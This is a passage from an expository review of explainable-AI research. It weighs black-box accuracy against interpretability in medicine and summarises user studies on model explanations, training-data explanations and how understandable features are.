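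Stakes alone can't explain the juries' votes, since the criminal justice scenario had high stakes yet drew the most votes for the least accurate system. The jurors' own reasons fit the votes better. They wanted explanations where a person could act on them, and cared less about accuracy where they distrusted the data behind it.

### The dispute in medicine

Ethicists disagree about whether hospitals may use a black box that outperforms readable models. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) found 44 papers that took a position on whether medical decision-support systems must be explainable. Of these, 27 argued against a general requirement and 17 argued for one. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers and found neither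 a consensus nor a trend over time.

The best-known case for accuracy is a 2019 paper by the ethicist Alex John London. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works, and London argues that careful trials are frequently more reliable than theories about mechanisms. Others who favour accuracy cite paracetamol and metformin, which doctors prescribe although nobody fully understands how they work. On this view, requiring explanations only for software is a double standard. It could also harm patients if it led doctors to use a less accurate test, which would miss more disease or lead to more unnecessary treatment.

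One reply is that drug trial results carry over to new hospitals better than model test results do. A model for diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the model and its training data. Good documentation of the model's development could reveal the problem, while an explanation of a single output might not, since a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

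Another reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but does know why they chose it for this patient. If the trials had included few people of the patient's age, the doctor could decide against it. Blackman and Veerapen think a doctor could do the same with a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. That requires a record of who those people were, which most of the better COVID-19 papers did not provide.

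Critics also argue that an accurate model doesn't guarantee better health, because doctors respond differently to software than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. Others, including Rudin, doubt that readable models are less accurate.

Some critics call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they can make doctors feel safe without reducing the uncertainty. Freyer and colleagues point out that critics have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some would drop the demand for explanations, while others would allow only models that are readable by design.

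Another worry is that nobody can take responsibility for harm caused by a system nobody understands. Some authors reply that a second doctor can settle disagreements between the first doctor and the software, or that relying on a sufficiently reliable system is itself responsible. Readable models don't remove the problem. Nussberger and colleagues mention a COVID-19 vaccination plan that put administrators ahead of frontline staff. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

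London's comparison with drugs is convincing only if researchers test the model's use on patients, as they would test a drug. Testing it on past records is much weaker. The Pittsburgh network did well on such records, but its developers had good reason to fear that it would send asthma patients home. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against black boxes compelling where the software acts alone, but not where a doctor considers its advice alongside other evidence. Their position depends on how well people recognise bad advice.

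### Missing a mistake in a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with a few deliberate exceptions, the same predictions.

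Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. Some participants saw how much each fact added to the price, and others saw only the prediction. The first experiment also included a group with no model. For each test apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

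Participants who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Participants who could see the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst, worse even than those given a black-box model.

On ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates, so participants would have done better by following the model. Those with the visible two-feature model didn't follow it noticeably more closely than those with the eight-feature black box. The researchers designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one.

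For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was far too high. It added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1.05 million for three, without accounting for how odd three bathrooms are with one bedroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without a model made the smallest errors, and those with a visible model made larger errors than those with a black box.

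The second experiment scaled the prices down to typical US levels and closely reproduced these results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here u₁ is the first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. If someone starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, the weight is 0.5. The weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. But people with a visible model were better at correcting its mistakes than in the first two experiments.

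In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. For them, the disadvantage of a visible model essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, and the last two experiments support this.

These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, where a readable model exposed a flaw. Doctors can use their medical knowledge to study such a model's curves at leisure, before anyone uses the model on a patient. The apartment experiments tested whether lay people notice a flaw while making a decision. A hospital could therefore have good reason to inspect a model's curves before adopting it and still not show them to every doctor on every case.

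### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

The apartment experiments used one kind of model and either showed or hid its workings. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared two interpretable types of model with two black-box types. It used one dataset about Portuguese students at risk of failing and another about house prices in the US county that includes Seattle, where tax assessors need to know which homes to inspect.

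Participants saw the profile of a student or a house, predicted how the model would classify it, and picked the feature that contributed most to the model's output. Neither task showed a statistically significant difference between interpretable and black-box models, and participants scored highest on black boxes, with or without SHAP explanations.

One reason was that people misread the interpretable models. When they saw a decision tree, they often chose the top feature as the most important, whether or not it was. Izza and colleagues showed that the top feature may not affect a particular result.

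Each comparison within a dataset had 160 observations per group, which may have been too few to detect a moderate advantage for either kind of model. If about 60% of the answers were right, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 11 percentage points. People may also predict a model's output from common sense. For example, someone could guess that a student with many absences will get a high risk score without knowing anything about the model.

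Bell and colleagues define explainability as how well people can predict and understand a model's output, which concerns what the model does more than how it works. A black box can do well by that definition. But such a model wouldn't help a doctor find an error like the asthma rule, because common sense leads people to expect a sensible answer in exactly the cases where the model gives a strange one.

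The study also found that the black boxes did better only on a measure suited to the task, the number of correct cases among the 25% they ranked highest. The two kinds of model performed similarly on general measures such as overall accuracy. If a school can help only a quarter of its students, the first measure is the relevant one, and comparing overall accuracy alone would not have shown the black boxes' advantage.

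### When more acceptance makes decisions worse

Medical experiments can test doctors directly, because the researchers know which advice is right. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial from *The Lancet Digital Health*. In 2023, the trial's 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions, or with predictions and marks on the scan showing the suspicious area. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

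When the AI gave correct advice with marks, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. If readers were right 80% of the time unaided, this would raise their accuracy to 88%. But the figure compares marked advice with no advice, and a correct prediction without marks might have helped nearly as much. It also leaves out cases where the AI was wrong. In the direct comparison that Yesil reports, readers rated marked predictions slightly more useful than unmarked ones, but this is not evidence that the marks improved their diagnoses. These figures therefore don't fully support the article's title.

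Readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because there were 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, so readers had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice.

The mix also affects whether a persuasive explanation is useful. In this invented example, a model makes 200 recommendations, and 140 are right. Each cell shows the number without explanations, then with them.

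| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 112 → 126 | 28 → 14 |
| Recommendation wrong | 18 → 36 | 42 → 24 |

The explanation increases the number of recommendations people accept from 130 to 162, but reduces the number of correct decisions from 154 to 150. This is because people accept 10 percentage points more of the right advice and 30 points more of the wrong advice.

Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, and let a and w be the increases in acceptance for right and wrong ones. The share of correct decisions then changes by

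$$p\,a-(1-p)\,w$$

With p = 0.70, this is 0.07 − 0.09, a loss of two percentage points. With p = 0.85, it is 0.085 − 0.045, a gain of four. The explanation therefore improves decisions if the model is right more than 75% of the time and worsens them below that.

Experiments on users therefore depend on data curation. Suppose a hospital finds that explanations help its doctors use a model that is right in 85% of cases. If a shortcut the model learned stops working at a second hospital, and the model is right in only 70% of cases there, the explanations will do harm unless the doctors become more sceptical. Counting correct decisions also treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad, although missing a bleed in the brain is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary check.

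To measure warranted acceptance, an experiment needs known answers, some wrong advice, and a group that gets the same advice without the explanation. A questionnaire on trust or satisfaction can't replace such an experiment. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but followed both models' predictions equally closely.

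The distinction matters for newer designs that use language models to write explanations. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They propose explaining in medical terms why a recommendation makes sense, whereas current tools might show only "+0.12" for age. Nurses would probably find this easier to follow, but a language model can write a fluent medical argument for the wrong dose. Meske and colleagues recognise that such explanations must stay faithful. They illustrate their proposal with mock-ups, which can't show whether nurses would make better decisions.

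### Telling people about the training data

All the explanations so far describe a model or its output, but people could also judge a model by its data, as the jurors did. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed a display that shows users how the developers collected the training data, whom the data describe, what they are suitable for and what problems they may have. They took the content from datasheets, which other researchers had designed for specialists as a standard form for documenting datasets, and rewrote it as questions and answers so that users could open only the topics that interested them.

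In the first study, 17 people saw a prototype and discussed it in interviews. All of them liked the idea, and 16 thought such information could affect their trust. Nine had not known that machine-learning systems can be unfair. One participant said the information would increase their trust "unless there is missing information or error in the data". An explanation of this kind should increase trust only when the data is sound.

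The two machine-learning experts in the study were more doubtful and expected lay people to have trouble with details such as pre-processing. One also feared that a section on known problems would lead to complaints whether or not the system was fair. Leaving out that section would remove the information that could most justifiably lower someone's trust.

In the second study, 27 people looked at four imaginary systems. They felt the display helped them think about the training process and influenced their trust, especially when the stakes were high. The experts again questioned whether lay people would understand it, but the lay people found it clear and useful.

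Neither finding shows that people can recognise unsuitable data. Someone may feel well informed by a table of patients' ages and still not notice that the hospital's oldest patients are missing. A stricter test would show one group a balanced dataset and another a skewed one, and check whether trust falls only in the second group. It would also include a case like the COVID-19 collections, where the problem lay in the combination of sources. Anik and Bunt (2023) have since argued, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, that researchers should study the harms of dataset explanations as well as the benefits.

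Individual training examples, which methods such as influence functions can identify, might be easier to understand than a description of the whole dataset. In interviews for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), developers often considered data quality the most important factor in a model's performance, but relied mainly on their own experience to curate data. They didn't trace predictions back to training examples because they hardly knew the methods for doing so. End users were open to seeing training data as an explanation, but didn't necessarily consider it a priority.

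### Choosing features that people say they understand

An explanation can also fail because one word in it is unclear. If a bank tells an applicant that their "income" and "character" were too low, only the first reason is clear. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for finding such problems before anyone trains a model. People rate eight statements about each numerical feature, or nine about each categorical feature, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

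The researchers tested the scale on 1,440 people, each of whom rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The answers formed two groups, one about whether people know what the feature means and how it is measured, and the other about whether it is relevant to the prediction. The same grouping held in the half of the sample that the researchers had set aside.

The scale measures how well people think they understand a feature, not whether they are right. The second group of statements is also only loosely about understanding. One reads "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". Someone who knows exactly how a postcode can stand in for ethnicity might strongly disagree, and the postcode would then be scored as harder to understand.

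A follow-up, *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), used the scale to choose features for two tasks. One was to predict which customers would leave a phone company, and the other was to predict from medical measurements who smokes. After removing incomplete and very fast responses, the researchers had ratings from 54 people. They then took the following steps:

1. Select the ten features that best predict the outcome.
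2. Of these ten, keep the five that people rated as easiest to understand.
3. Train a model on those five, and compare it with one trained on the five best predictors.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two classes. Difficulty runs from 1 (easiest) to 5.

| Task and model | Accuracy, best predictors | Accuracy, easier features | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
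| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% | 2.15 → 1.84 |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% | 2.06 → 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% | 2.56 → 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% | 2.56 → 2.20 |

Using the easier features lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that a developer can often replace an obscure feature with a clearer one while losing little accuracy, at least when several features carry similar information. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy both models lost by using only five features.

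The gain in understandability is less certain. Each feature had only about 13 or 14 ratings, which varied widely. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by one point, a feature's score has a standard error of about 0.27. Some features would then get low scores by luck even if all ten were equally easy, so picking the lowest-scoring ones would reduce the measured average difficulty. Collecting new ratings for the chosen features would show how much of the gain is real.

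Some of the scores are also strange. For example, people rated "partner" as the hardest of the phone company's features to understand. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that the way the feature was measured confused people. People may also have understood the word but not seen why having a partner should affect a phone contract, which would lower the relevance ratings.

No users have judged the resulting explanations, and the published examples suggest that clear features aren't enough. One explanation for a phone customer includes "their techsupport category is not No". Another, from the model with the best predictors, gives a customer's tenure as 6,487.79. The dataset counts tenure in months, so this would be about 540 years. The number probably came from a processing error, but even a reader who knows what "tenure" means could easily miss the error because the explanation gives no unit.
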